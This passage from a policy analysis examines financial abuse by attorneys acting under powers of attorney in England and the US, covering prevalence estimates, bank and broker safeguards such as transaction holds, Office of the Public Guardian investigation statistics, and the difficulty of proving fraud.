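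Estimates of financial abuse in care homes vary widely depending on whether residents or staff are surveyed. *Global approaches to older abuse research in institutional care settings*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 32.8% of residents reported financial abuse over six months. In other studies, between 2.1% and 3.3% of staff had seen it. Staff may not know what a relative does with a resident's bank account, and they have reason to keep quiet about colleagues. The studies also used different definitions, and much of this research concerns theft by staff, so none of these percentages measures the rate of abuse by attorneys.

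Dalley and colleagues considered surveying people without capacity but used court judgments instead. There was no list from which to draw a sample, and a survey would have been expensive. They also doubted that accounts of abuse by relatives would be reliable, since some would rest on hearsay or guesswork.

### Thirty-four court cases

In *Exploring financial abuse as a feature of family life*, Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues (2017) began with 63 Court of Protection judgments from 1 January to 9 November 2015, posted on BAILII, a free legal website. They excluded 27 that dealt with medical treatment or deprivation of liberty and overlooked two. The remaining 34 concerned how attorneys or deputies had managed money, or who should do so. Lush decided 32 of them.

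Eighteen of the 34 cases showed financial misbehaviour. In at least 12 of the 34, attorneys or deputies had failed to keep or provide accounts. Care home fees were in arrears in ten cases, and at least ten involved actual or alleged improper gifts. One son charged his mother £400 a day for visiting her and acting as her attorney. Her care fees were £29,000 in arrears, and he argued that her estate needed no protection because he was her only heir. In another case, a brother and sister had each taken around £20,000, which they regarded as their inheritance, from their mother's account.

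The 53% figure (18 of 34) can't be used to estimate how many attorneys misbehave, because most of these cases reached court through an OPG investigation or an existing family dispute. The sample is also limited to published judgments. The Public Guardian brought 18 of the 34 cases, whereas Lush dealt with 313 safeguarding applications from the Public Guardian in 2014 alone. The judgments show what misbehaviour looks like when a court examines it, largely as one judge saw it.

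The same problem affects the study's findings about families. Relatives were in dispute in 23 cases, 14 of which also involved financial misbehaviour. Hostility may encourage theft, since a daughter who resents her brother may feel entitled to more than he gets. But hostile relatives are also more likely to complain, so a son who steals from his mother while his sisters trust him may never appear in a court judgment.

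Unpaid care fees look like the most useful warning sign. Eight of the ten cases with arrears also seemed to involve abuse, and Lush remarked repeatedly on the connection. The proportion would be much lower among ordinary families. Suppose attorneys manage money for 10,000 care home residents and 100 of them steal. If half of the thieves fall behind with the fees, along with 5% of the honest attorneys, 50 of the 545 late payers will be thieves, or about one in eleven. That is still nine times the rate among all the attorneys, so a care home has good reason to ask about unpaid fees but shouldn't assume theft.

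### What American agencies and relatives see

The American study *Abuse of Vulnerable Older Adults by Designated Surrogate Decision Makers* (Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues, 2020) collected more than 400 cases of abuse confirmed by adult protective services, the local agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults. In 47% of the cases, the abuser held or claimed to hold authority to make decisions for the victim. Of those abusers, 85% held or claimed to hold a power of attorney, which amounts to about 40% of all the cases.

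That is a large share, but it doesn't show that attorneys are more likely than other people to commit abuse. If 60% of vulnerable older people in those six counties had an attorney, attorneys would probably account for many of the cases even if they were more honest than average. The cases also included abuse other than theft. Almost a quarter of the cases involved an earlier confirmed report, which is worrying whatever the overall rate, because the authorities had already had a chance to intervene.

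Asking relatives can uncover cases that never reached an agency. Chan and Stum (2020), in *Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, mapped 23 families in which a relative described exploitation, most of it unreported. Fifteen families had more than one perpetrator. Some of these perpetrators may not have been attorneys, but the finding weakens the case for relying on one relative to prevent abuse by another.

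In *Understanding Risk and Protective Factors for Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, Vincenti and Chapman (2019) interviewed 48 people whose families had appointed attorneys. Eighteen alleged exploitation, 27 did not and three didn't know. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to researchers, so the 38% who alleged exploitation is not a reliable estimate of how often attorneys steal. The study still improves on the court cases because it includes families without exploitation, which allows a comparison.

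Vincenti and Steinman (2020) made such a comparison with survey data in *Family Dynamics and Elder Financial Exploitation by Family-Member Powers-of-Attorney Agents*. Exploitation was associated with conflict over fairness, a sense of entitlement, and expectations that relatives would repay help with money or property. The son in the first section who believed his mother owed him for his lost working days would fit this pattern. But a sister who has decided her brother is a thief may remember him as more entitled than he seemed at the time. Researchers would learn more by interviewing families when the principal signs the power of attorney and again years later.

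Relatives also complained of secrecy. In *Power of Attorney Factors and Conditions Influencing Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, Crittenden, Bobitt and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 people from 24 exploited families, who described lawyers with conflicts of interest and a lack of transparency about the arrangements. The researchers recommend legal requirements for reporting or registration. The interviews support the view that secrecy made the relatives' position worse, but the study had no comparison families, so it cannot show how much theft registration would prevent.

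### Losses in bank reports

Banks see payments that victims may not remember. American banks and money transfer firms must report suspected financial crime to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and since 2013 the form has had a box for elder financial exploitation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, analysed these reports in *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019). When an older person lost money, the average loss was $34,200, and 7% of losses exceeded $100,000.

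CFPB's *FinCEN SARs Report Webinar* (2019) divides the losses by type of suspect, using a random sample of 1,051 reports filed between April 2013 and September 2017.

| Suspect | Reports with a loss to the older person | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 75% | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| Family member | 82% | $42,700 | $24,900 |
| Caregiver outside the family | 76% | $57,800 | $21,800 |
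| Fiduciary | 88% | $83,600 | $33,800 |

Fiduciaries caused the largest average loss, $83,600, and the largest median loss, $33,800. A person with lawful access to every account can take more than a stranger who has to trick the victim into each payment. The average is well over twice the median, so a few very large thefts must have raised it, and the median is a better guide to the typical case. Guardians and trustees are also fiduciaries, so neither figure covers attorneys alone.

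All these losses are probably higher than those in cases that banks don't report. A bank need not report suspected abuse involving less than $5,000, so an attorney who takes $200 a week may stay below the threshold for months. The reports also record suspicions, and some of the suspects will have been innocent.

The dollar amounts in reports of suspected elder financial exploitation have risen steeply. Financial firms filed 63,500 reports concerning $1.7 billion in 2017 and 62,014 concerning more than $3.4 billion in 2020, according to CFPB's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2021). FinCEN counted $27 billion in suspicious activity for the year to June 2023. NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2024), a summary by an association of state credit union supervisors, gives the number of reports for that year as 155,415.

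We can learn little about attorneys from this increase. Scams by strangers made up 80% of the reported activity in the latest year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN* (2024). FinCEN also counted reports partly in a new way, by searching for a key term that it had asked banks to use since 2022. The $27 billion averages about $174,000 per report, five times the average loss that the CFPB had found earlier. The gap may be partly because totals for suspicious activity can include failed attempts, as the CFPB's $1.7 billion did.

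Estimates of how much older Americans lose to financial abuse also vary widely. The CFPB cites two, $2.9 billion and $36.5 billion a year, and attributes the difference largely to definitions and methods.

### Where one in eight came from

In August 2017, Lush told the BBC that he had suggested in 1998 that abuse probably occurred in one in eight cases, and that nothing since had changed his mind. The *Daily Mail* reported this as one in eight elderly people becoming victims of fraud when they let family or friends control their money.

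An earlier version of the estimate covered only cases brought to the Court of Protection. Brown, Burns and Wilson (2003), in *Suspected financial abuse among cases administered by the PGO*, record Lush's suggestion that 10% to 15% of those cases involved some abuse or impropriety. The midpoint of that range is 12.5%, or one in eight, so the one-in-eight figure probably began as a judge's impression of the cases that came before the court. In the 1990s those included cases about people who had never made a power of attorney, but did not include unregistered powers.

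Butler Cole (2017), in *Lasting powers of attorney in the news*, calculated that if the estimate applied to every registered power, abuse would have affected about 300,000 of the 2.5 million then on the register. That is more than 200 times the number of cases the OPG had investigated that year. Lush acknowledged in the same interview that there was "no real research" on the extent of abuse.

The Ministry of Justice replied that the OPG's investigations had increased significantly. They had risen by 45% in a year, to 1,266. This reasonably answered the charge that nobody was looking for abuse, but it did not show how common abuse was, since investigations can increase without any rise in abuse.

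Professionals' experience doesn't show how common the abuse is either. Solicitors Journal's *Majority of inheritance advisors say they have seen clients* reports a survey by STEP, a professional body for inheritance advisers, in which 70% of British practitioners had observed actual or suspected financial abuse. A rate of about 0.4% of clients would produce that result if each practitioner had dealt with 300 clients, but the rate would have to be about 4% if each had dealt with 30.

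### Fewer than four in ten thousand

The OPG opened 3,645 investigations in a year and has 10.6 million powers on its register, which is about 3.4 investigations for every 10,000 powers. In 2016 to 2017, the rate was about 5.1. The rate has fallen by a third, although the number of investigations has nearly tripled, because the register has grown even faster. Many of the new powers belong to healthy people whose attorneys have never used them, so the lower rate doesn't show that attorneys have become more honest.

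During the argument over Lush's estimate, The Transparency Project (2017), a legal education charity, suggested that reported figures were a more reliable guide than speculation, though it thought the truth was probably somewhere between the two. The reported figures are better documented, but they cover only what the OPG investigated, and a principal with advanced dementia is unlikely to report a theft.

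The case of a man whom Dalley and colleagues call K shows how abuse can go uncounted. According to his great-niece, he was ill and confused in hospital in August 2011 when he signed an LPA in favour of a paid companion. His relatives obtained his bank statements only after his death. Excluding regular bills, spending from his accounts rose from £5,739 in 2010 to £86,189 in 2012, a year he spent mostly in a care home. About £64,000 went to clothes shops and supermarkets in 18 months. A survey of private households would have missed him while he was in the care home, and his family believed that the police would not investigate because the evidence would fall short.

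The number of investigations is a count of concerns that the OPG took seriously. It isn't a strict minimum for the number of thefts either, because some investigations find no abuse and others concern deputies or decisions about care.

The choice of denominator affects the rate even more. If the earlier rough estimate is right and attorneys are using 531,000 of the powers to handle money for someone without capacity, the OPG's investigations each year equal about 0.7% of those powers, 20 times the rate for the whole register.

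The OPG's count of investigations is weak evidence of how common abuse is, even after adjusting for unreported cases. Researchers in New York estimated that only one in 44 cases of financial abuse reached agencies that help victims. Multiplying the OPG's investigations by 44 gives a yearly rate of 1.5% of all registered powers, or 30% of the 531,000. The second result is hard to believe. The New York ratio covers every kind of financial abuse in another country, and an attorney on a public register may be easier to report than a relative with the victim's bank card.

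Lush's estimate and the OPG's count also cover different periods. The OPG counted investigations in a single year, whereas Lush's one in eight is the share of cases in which abuse ever occurred. If attorneys acted for eight years and 1.7% of the honest ones began stealing each year, about one in eight would have stolen by the end. That yearly rate is lower than the 2.7% of older New Yorkers who reported financial exploitation of any kind. One in eight is therefore possible for attorneys who serve a long time, but Lush had no sample of them to support it.

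## 2008 to 2026: banks and brokers as gatekeepers

A bank can question an attorney's payment before the money leaves the account, while a court may review it years later. The bank can also compare the payment with years of the principal's earlier spending. K's bank could have seen his spending rise sharply after he appointed his paid companion as his attorney, but his relatives saw the statements only after his death.

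A bank knows much less about the family, so a cashier asked to send a large sum to a customer's daughter can't tell whether she is stealing it or recovering what she spent on his care. If the bank pays a thief, the customer may never get the money back. Fiduciaries caused the largest average losses in American banks' reports. But refusing an honest daughter may leave care bills unpaid, and in some US states a court can penalise the bank for it.

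Greenleaf Trust describes a similar dilemma for trustees. An attorney may tell a trustee to end the principal's trust and hand over the assets. The trustee shouldn't obey automatically, but states that adopt the model Act can make a trustee liable for refusing unreasonably.

### When an American bank must accept a power

Section 120 of the model Act, as enacted by the D.C. Council, gives a bank seven business days to accept a notarised power or ask for supporting documents. The bank can ask the attorney to certify facts under penalty of perjury, supply a translation or provide a lawyer's opinion, though it must explain in writing why it needs the opinion. Once it has what it asked for, it has five business days to accept the power, and it can't insist on its own form.

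If a bank wrongly refuses, a court can order it to accept the power of attorney and pay the legal costs. Section 120 doesn't provide compensation for bills that went unpaid in the meantime, although a family may have a claim under other laws. A bank may therefore have little to lose by refusing a family that can't afford to sue.

The bank can refuse if it knows the power has ended, if the attorney won't certify the facts, or if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or doesn't cover the transaction. It can also refuse if it has reported suspected abuse by the attorney to adult protective services, or knows that somebody else has. The District added that a bank can refuse if the attorney is charged with an offence within the family against the principal, or is under a protection order obtained for the principal.

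A bank can refuse a power of attorney because of an abuse report without having to prove theft. This is useful in an emergency, but a brother who resents his sister's appointment could make a report, tell the bank and leave her unable to pay their father's bills.

The District also tightened the rule on forged signatures. A bank that keeps a sample of the principal's signature must use commercially reasonable procedures to check the one on the document. If it doesn't, it can't claim to have accepted the power in good faith.

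Under a New York law that took effect on 13 June 2021, a power of attorney no longer has to copy the official wording exactly, as long as it substantially conforms. A bank has ten business days to accept the power or give written reasons for rejecting it. If the attorney replies to a rejection, the bank has seven more business days to decide. If it refuses unreasonably, a court can award damages, including legal fees. Under earlier law, the attorney could ask only for an order compelling acceptance. The 2021 law also protects banks that accept a power in good faith.

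### A transfer of $40,000

Suppose an 82-year-old man with dementia lives in Washington and has $150,000 in the bank. His daughter holds a notarised general power of attorney that does not mention gifts or pay. She asks a cashier to move $40,000 from his account to hers.

The power covers transfers, so the cashier has to find out what this one is for. If the daughter paid the deposit on her father's care home from her own savings, she is entitled to be repaid, and the home's receipt would be enough proof. If she says he wanted her to have the money, she is describing a gift that the document does not authorise, and the bank can refuse the transfer on that ground. Even if the document allowed gifts, $40,000 would be more than twice the default limit, which follows the federal gift tax exclusion of $19,000 in 2026.

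She might instead say that the money is for "his expenses" and offer no receipt. The bank could ask her to certify this under penalty of perjury and rely on her answer. Or it could report its suspicion to adult protective services and decline the transfer.

If the bank pays in good faith without asking any questions, section 119 protects it and the father bears the loss. The protection does not apply if the employee handling the transfer actually knows that the attorney is exceeding or misusing her authority. The Act allows banks to stop a theft but gives them only a weak incentive to look for one, because a cashier who hears "it's a gift" and pays anyway is in a worse legal position than one who never asked.

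### Trusted contacts and temporary holds

Brokers have a more detailed procedure. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under federal oversight, introduced two rules in February 2018.

Rule 4512 requires a broker to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, an adult whom the broker may call about possible exploitation or the customer's health. The contact has no authority over the account, and the customer can decline to name anyone. A customer who names their attorney as the trusted contact gains very little protection, because the broker would have nobody else to call if it suspected the attorney.

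Rule 2165 lets a broker hold a payment or a securities transaction if it reasonably believes somebody is exploiting the customer. It covers every customer aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their interests. The hold can last 15 business days, then 10 more if the broker's own review supports the suspicion. Since 2022, the broker has been able to add another 30 business days if it has reported the matter to a state agency or a court.

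If the father's money were in a brokerage account, the daughter might therefore wait three, five or eleven weeks. The broker would have two business days to notify the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account, but it could leave out the daughter if it suspected her. The rule allows holds but does not require them, and it protects the broker from FINRA discipline but not from a lawsuit.

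State laws can provide that further protection. In 2016 the state securities regulators' association published a model law that gives brokers and investment advisers immunity for holds made in good faith. A hold can last 15 business days, or up to 25 if a state agency requests an extension. Some states cover banks as well. Since 2017, Texas has let banks hold a suspicious transaction for ten business days, or longer if investigators ask.

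The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects trained staff at banks, brokers and insurers from liability for reporting suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to the authorities, provided they act in good faith and with reasonable care. The firm gets the same protection if it has trained its staff. This addresses banks' concern about breaching a customer's confidence, but the Act doesn't cover holds on transactions, and a report alone doesn't prevent a transfer.

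No one appears to have published how often firms hold attorneys' transactions, or how many of the held transactions were thefts. There is better evidence about training. Researchers at Virginia Tech evaluated AARP's BankSafe course by comparing trained and untrained frontline staff over six months, and AARP reports that the trained staff saved 16 times as much money. A few large cases could account for much of the difference. The result also includes scams by strangers, so it doesn't show how well cashiers can recognise a dishonest attorney, and it leaves out honest customers whose payments the staff delayed.

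### Obstructive banks in Britain

Complaints in Britain are mostly about banks that obstruct honest attorneys. An investigation by the consumer group Which? (2022) drew on a survey of more than 8,000 members with a registered LPA. The problems they most often reported were staff who didn't understand LPAs (60%), a complicated process (38%) and delays (28%). Some banks lost documents or demanded needless trips to a branch.

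One attorney, Adam, wanted to ask HSBC to write off his mother's credit card debt or agree a new payment plan. In August 2020 the bank told him to visit a branch, although he had a health condition and Covid vaccines did not yet exist. He eventually managed to apply online but heard nothing. HSBC had added the lasting power of attorney to its credit card system in March 2021 without telling him.

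Which?'s *Almost 3 in 10 struggle to use power of attorney at banks* reports on a survey of 1,530 attorneys in December 2023. Most had no difficulty, but some of the others lost a lot. Post Office Money refused to close the savings account of John Chappell's father because it wrongly believed the LPA was not properly certified. Chappell's solicitor needed more than two years to get the money out, and legal fees used up over half of it.

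Anne Bell's case shows how a fraud check can go wrong. The Co-operative Bank flagged a payment to her mother's care home as possibly fraudulent and asked Bell to ring and confirm it. When she rang, the bank wouldn't speak to her, because it held a telephone password only for her sister, the other attorney.

Some banks also make joint appointments hard to use. NatWest, Santander, Lloyds, HSBC and several others told Which? that attorneys who must act together could not use online or mobile banking and, in some cases, could not have a debit card. This gives principals a reason to let each attorney act alone, so that the attorneys can easily buy food and pay carers for them.

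### What British regulators expect

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a bank to give an attorney the same support as it would give the customer. The FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances* drew on information from seven banks and building societies about how they deal with attorneys and bereaved families. The FCA published the detailed findings in April 2025 as *Retail banks' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*.

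The FCA supported efforts to prevent financial abuse, but found that some customers and their representatives had gone long periods without access to money for essential bills. Staff were sometimes unsure what to do when a customer suddenly lost capacity or needed funds urgently. Most of the firms gave attorneys few ways to use the account. The FCA thought this was often because the firms had not invested in better access, in which case a restriction such as the lack of online access can't be counted as a safeguard.

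The OPG has no statutory power to tell banks how to manage customers' accounts, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Bank Services*. The office has been working with the UK Regulators Network on new joint guidance.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that if a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent is trying to defraud the customer, it must check that the customer authorised the payment before making it. This check works well while the principal has capacity, but a principal with advanced dementia can't confirm anything, so the bank has to ask someone else, such as another attorney. Since October 2024, banks have also been able to delay a payment for up to four business days to investigate suspected fraud by someone other than the payer.

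### What a delay costs

Suppose the daughter in Washington is honest and has put the $40,000 care home deposit on a credit card that charges 22% a year. A three-week hold would cost her about $510 in interest, and an eleven-week hold about $1,860.

If one held transfer in ten is a theft, ten holds of eleven weeks would cost the nine honest families about $16,700 in total and could save the one victim $40,000. But if half the thieves still get the money when the hold ends, the average saving falls to $20,000, and the holds are barely worthwhile. Three-week holds would cost the honest families only about $4,600. A short hold with a prompt investigation is therefore much better than a long one in which nobody examines the evidence.

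Those sums leave out some serious harms, such as a care home threatening to evict a resident over unpaid fees. A bank can reduce such harms by holding only the disputed transfer and continuing to pay the home, the carers and the gas bill directly.

Holds can also interfere with the principal's own choices. A man of 70 who understands his finances is free to give his daughter $40,000, even if the bank thinks it foolish, yet Rule 2165 covers him because of his age. The bank should speak to him alone and, if he understands the gift and confirms it freely, let it go through. A hold is much easier to justify when the principal can't explain the payment and the attorney refuses to explain it.

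### The Powers of Attorney Bill

On 12 November 2024 the Labour MP Fabian Hamilton introduced a bill that would have put new duties on banks and care homes. In his speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 contributions to the Powers of Attorney Bill 2024-26* (2024), he proposed that banks contact the principal or a GP before activating an LPA, and monitor spending before and after activation. The government would regulate these procedures. Care homes would have to update the OPG's register when an attorney produced an LPA for a new resident who lacked capacity.

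Hamilton described the case of Carolyn Stephens, whose widowed father met a woman in 2012. A registrar later refused to marry the couple because the father couldn't answer basic questions, such as where he lived. A week afterwards, the woman obtained a lasting power of attorney over his money and care with a solicitor's signature. If his bank had asked him the same questions, it might have reached the same conclusion as the registrar. But the woman had already begun answering his phone, so the bank would have needed to see him in person.

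Banks cannot always speak to the principal. One attorney told Which? that a bank had asked to speak to her mother, who had several forms of dementia, could not talk and no longer recognised her daughter. A GP could have confirmed the mother's condition, but not whether the daughter was honest.

Monitoring of attorneys would also miss thefts that don't depend on an LPA. In another of Hamilton's cases, a husband moved £50,000 out of a joint account while his wife was dying in a hospice. As a joint holder, he probably didn't need an LPA to do so.

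The duty on care homes could have been valuable because English attorneys don't have to tell the OPG when they start acting. Reports from care homes would have given it a partial list of attorneys to check, though the list would have missed those acting for people who live at home.

The Bill did not become law. Westminster Brief's *Powers of Attorney Bill* records no activity after Hamilton introduced it, and notes that most bills of this type get no further than a first reading. MPs were due to debate it on 17 January 2025 but did not. UK Parliament's *Powers of Attorney Bill* (2025) lists it under the 2024–26 session. It fell when that session ended because private members' bills can't carry over.

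### Access without full control

Many people want less help than a power of attorney provides. *If I Needed Someone* (2025), by the British charity Money and Mental Health, argues that these powers give the trusted person too much control and can't adjust to a condition that comes and goes. When the charity asked people with mental health problems what support they would want, Lees, one of its researchers, reports that the most popular answer was specific, one-off help, followed by continuing but limited help. A smaller group wanted to hand over more control.

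British banks may offer a third-party mandate, which lets a trusted person manage one account, for example by withdrawing cash or handling direct debits. Which?'s *Banking with dementia* explains that a mandate applies only at that bank and that the customer must set it up while they have mental capacity. A mandate suits someone recovering from an operation much better than someone with dementia.

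View-only access carries less risk. A son with this access could notice an unpaid care bill or a strange transfer in his mother's account, but he couldn't move her money. If she gave him her card and PIN instead, he could steal from her, and the bank couldn't tell which of them had made a payment.

A spending limit lets the helper pay for things but caps the loss. Suppose the retired bus driver keeps £60,000 in savings and has the bank move £300 a week to a separate account that his daughter has a card for. She can buy his food and pay the barber. If she stole the full £300 every week, she would take £15,600 in a year and leave most of his savings untouched.

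If his boiler fails and a new one costs £2,500, the payment exceeds the limit and needs approval. He can approve it himself while he has capacity. Once he loses capacity, somebody else must, and if that person is his daughter, the limit no longer protects him. Her brother could approve payments above the limit instead, which would give the father most of the protection of a joint appointment without requiring two signatures for everyday purchases such as groceries.

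The British government once proposed a similar cap for people who had never made an LPA. PAM Insight's *UK plans reform access child trust funds* describes a scheme that would have let families withdraw up to £2,500 from a relative's cash accounts without going to the Court of Protection. The cap would have limited losses, but for many people it would have covered no more than a few weeks of care.

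UK Finance, the banks' trade association, had already produced a *Mental Capacity, Mental Health and other Decision-Making Limitations Toolkit* for bank staff and policy teams, and it runs a working group on third-party access. Lees wants the FCA to bring more organisations into that group. Lees also wants banks and the government to make a voluntary agreement, with new rules if that fails.

On 5 November 2026 UK Finance announced initiatives to improve access to banking for people who face barriers to managing their money, including those with limited or fluctuating capacity. In *Mental capacity and financial independence*, an article for financial advisers, the solicitor Bolwig (2026) says the proposals raise questions about how to support clients' independence while protecting them from exploitation. Banks could sensibly start with view-only access, since a relative who misused it could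 invade the customer's privacy but not empty the account.

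## 2007 to 2026: what happens after abuse is suspected

A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for a few weeks. Somebody else must then find out whether the attorney is stealing, end the attorney's authority and try to recover any money already taken. In England and Wales the OPG investigates, but it needs the Court of Protection to remove an attorney and the police to pursue a crime, and most reports reach neither the court nor the police.

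### Who notices

Someone with advanced dementia may not know that money is missing. A mother who does know may keep quiet, because her son drives her to hospital appointments or because she would rather lose £20,000 than see him in prison. Nobody else routinely sees the accounts. The law firm Anthony Gold points out in *Investigating claims against attorneys and deputies who have abused vulnerable persons* that an attorney can manage a person's finances for decades without any contact with the OPG.

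Discovery therefore depends on someone being close enough to notice something odd. A council may notice unpaid care fees, or a sister may notice her brother's new car, but an isolated widow may have nobody. Even so, people report more concerns than they used to. According to Anthony Gold's *Complaints against Deputies and Lasting Powers of Attorneys*, referrals to the OPG rose by 42% in a year, to 3,653 in 2011 to 2012, and have more than tripled since.

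A principal cannot use an LPA to keep investigators out. Wrigleys' *Lasting Power of Attorney* (2014) describes an LPA with a clause barring every public authority from obtaining information about the principal's property and finances. In *Public Guardian v VT*, Denzil Lush held that the clause was contrary to public policy, partly because it would stifle any investigation of the attorney's misconduct. If such clauses were valid, a dishonest son who helped his father fill in the form could add one to protect himself.

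### Concerns the OPG turns away

In 2025 to 2026, people raised 13,183 concerns with the OPG, 17% more than the year before. It accepted 3,645 (28%) for investigation and directed the remaining 9,538 to other services.

Many of the concerns that the Office of the Public Guardian declined to investigate may have described real thefts. According to its *Investigations at OPG* (2026), the office cannot investigate if the principal has died or has capacity, the attorney has stepped down, someone has already revoked the power, or the concern is about somebody other than the attorney or deputy. It can suggest that the person who raised the concern try the police or the local council.

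The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) has given two different versions of the capacity condition. In 2025 it told care professionals that the principal must lack the capacity to deal with the concerns themselves, but its form for reporting concerns requires the principal to have lacked capacity when the events happened. Suppose the retired bus driver's daughter took £15,000 in March, when he still understood his finances, and another £10,000 in October, when he no longer did. On the form's wording, the OPG could investigate only the second transfer, although by October he could not pursue the first one himself.

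The condition is reasonable because a capable adult can revoke the power, ask for the money back or decide to forgive the theft, and a public office should not overrule that choice. But legal capacity is a poor guide to whether somebody can stand up to a relative. If the bus driver understands exactly what his daughter has taken but depends on her for his meals, he may feel as unable to act as a man with dementia.

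An attorney can also escape investigation by resigning, which ends the OPG's authority to look into past losses. The OPG tells attorneys who may face removal that they can step down, and last year this was one reason it dropped 33 planned court applications. A quick resignation is usually better for the principal than a year of litigation, since it stops further losses. If there was no other attorney, the principal will need a deputy, who can examine the old bank statements.

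Officials' mistakes can have the same effect. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Delays and misinformation resulted in a lost opportunity to investigate the actions* recounts the complaint of Mrs R, whose father had appointed her, her stepmother and her stepbrother as attorneys under an EPA in 2003. When she became worried about the attorneys, the Court of Protection took 18 weeks to tell her to contact the OPG. The OPG then gave her wrong information and corrected it too late.

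### About four court actions for every hundred concerns

The Office of the Public Guardian closed 2,982 investigations in 2025 to 2026. Of these, 13% resulted in Court of Protection action, 5% ended with another remedy, such as a revised account from the attorney a few months later, and 82% required no further action. The office accepted 28% of the concerns it received. If the same shares applied to those, then out of every 100 concerns, roughly 4 would lead to court action, 1 to another remedy, and 23 to no further action after being accepted.

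| Outcome | Out of 100 concerns |
|---|---|
| Directed to another service | 72 |
| Investigated, no further action | 23 |
| Investigated, settled by agreed steps | 1 |
| Investigated, Court of Protection action | 4 |

These figures cover different groups of cases, because many of the investigations that the OPG closed began the year before and many that it accepted are still open. The year's court actions, about 390, equal about 3% of its 13,183 concerns. The true figure for any one year's concerns will be known only when the last of those investigations has closed.

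The 82% includes more than false alarms. It covers cases where the OPG found no evidence of wrongdoing, cases where its questions were enough to put the problem right, and cases it had to abandon because the principal died. The attorneys who eventually arranged to pay their relative's care home, after it had threatened eviction, are in the second group. The published figures do not separate the three.

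In 99% of the OPG's cases, the court neither rejected its application nor ordered it to pay costs, against a target of 98%. This suggests that the OPG selects its cases cautiously. This caution protects families from weak cases, but with such a high target, the OPG has little reason to bring a borderline case, even if the principal stands to lose a great deal.

The OPG has also stopped opening full investigations over unpaid care home fees alone. It now starts by writing to the attorneys about the debt and asking them to act. This makes sense for muddled or overstretched families, who probably account for most arrears. But in the court judgments that Dalley and colleagues studied, arrears usually accompanied abuse, and an attorney who is stealing can pay the bill from the principal's remaining savings and keep stealing. Asking for three months of bank statements along with the payment would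 catch some of these attorneys at little cost.

In October 2026, Professional Adviser's *Advisers urged to remain 'alert' as LPA financial misconduct complaints rise* (2026) reported that complaints of financial misconduct under LPAs had reached a record of almost 12,000, citing a freedom of information request. This is probably the financial part of the 13,183 concerns, which also cover neglect, deputies and the older EPAs, though it could be a count for a different 12 months. Either way, it counts unchecked allegations, so it is not comparable with the 3,645 investigations. The OPG separately received 4,837 complaints last year about its own service, on matters such as mislaid documents.

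### Seventeen months

Investigations took an average of 198 working days in 2025 to 2026, up from 138 the year before and nearly three times the target of 70. The OPG completes many more investigations than it did in 2017 to 2018, when the total was 1,729, according to IBB Law's *Power of Attorney Misconduct Investigations Up by 44%*. But last year it took on 663 more cases than it closed, and the 3,224 still open in March 2026 are about 13 months' work at the current pace. The OPG is hiring investigators and testing AI tools to reduce their paperwork.

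After investigators sign off a case, getting a final court order takes an average of 161 working days, or 72 if the attorney agrees to the outcome beforehand. Including the average investigation, a contested case takes about 17 months and an agreed one about 13. An attorney who takes £2,000 a month could take another £34,000 before a contested case ends, compared with about £22,000 if the investigation had met its target.

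The Court of Protection can suspend an attorney and appoint an interim deputy before a case ends, as it did in *Re YW*. The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) assesses the risk to the principal within two working days in 97% of cases. These measures help most when the danger is obvious from the first report. If the only sign is a pattern of cash withdrawals, the OPG may need months of bank statements before it can justify asking for a suspension.

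Delay also increases the number of cases that end with the principal's death. The death rate among principals in these cases is not published, but many are very old or seriously ill. If one in five died each year, about 16% would die during an investigation of average length, compared with 6% if the OPG met its target. Deaths at the 16% rate would account for roughly a fifth of the investigations that end with no further action.

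American families have no equivalent of the OPG, but adult protective services can investigate, and the model Act lets a wide range of people ask a court to review an attorney's conduct. Keilitz and colleagues interviewed 16 experts, who wanted courts to produce standard forms for attorneys' accounts, limit extensions of the deadline for filing them, and pay for qualified people to investigate. Limiting extensions would cost very little and would make it harder for a dishonest attorney to delay.

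Minnesota has gone further. *Minnesota law meant to help prevent financial exploitation of vulnerable adults now* (Russell, 2026) describes an expedited procedure, in effect since January 2026, that lets a court issue an injunction and freeze assets. A freeze at the start is more useful than a judgment two years later, provided the court leaves enough money available for the principal's care.

### Proving that an attorney was dishonest

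In England and Wales, section 4 of the Fraud Act 2006 created an offence of fraud by abuse of position. It applies to someone expected to "safeguard, or not to act against, the financial interests of another person". The prosecution must prove that the defendant dishonestly abused that position and intended to make a gain or cause a loss. Failing to act can count as abuse, so an attorney who deliberately lets a valuable claim lapse could be guilty. The maximum sentence is ten years.

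An attorney plainly holds such a position. The difficulty is usually proving dishonesty, because the power allows the attorney to move the money, so using the account is not suspicious in itself. The jury must first decide what the attorney actually knew or believed, and then whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people.

The bus driver's daughter paid £2,500 from his account towards a car for his grandson. This probably broke the Mental Capacity Act's limit on gifts, and a court could make her repay it. But a jury could easily acquit her if her father had helped his other grandchildren in the same way and she believed he would have wanted to help this one. An acquittal would be less likely if she had recorded the payment in her ledger as a boiler repair and produced a false invoice. The false entry would be better evidence of dishonesty than the payment, because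 someone who thinks a gift is proper has no reason to disguise it.

An attorney may also say that the principal agreed. In *R v Hinks* (2000), the House of Lords held that a person who acts dishonestly can steal property even by accepting a legally valid gift. Consent is therefore not a complete defence, but it makes dishonesty harder to prove, particularly when the only other witness to the conversation has dementia or has died. A conviction also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the OPG and the Court of Protection need only find that misconduct was more likely than not, so evidence strong enough to remove an attorney may be too weak to convict one.

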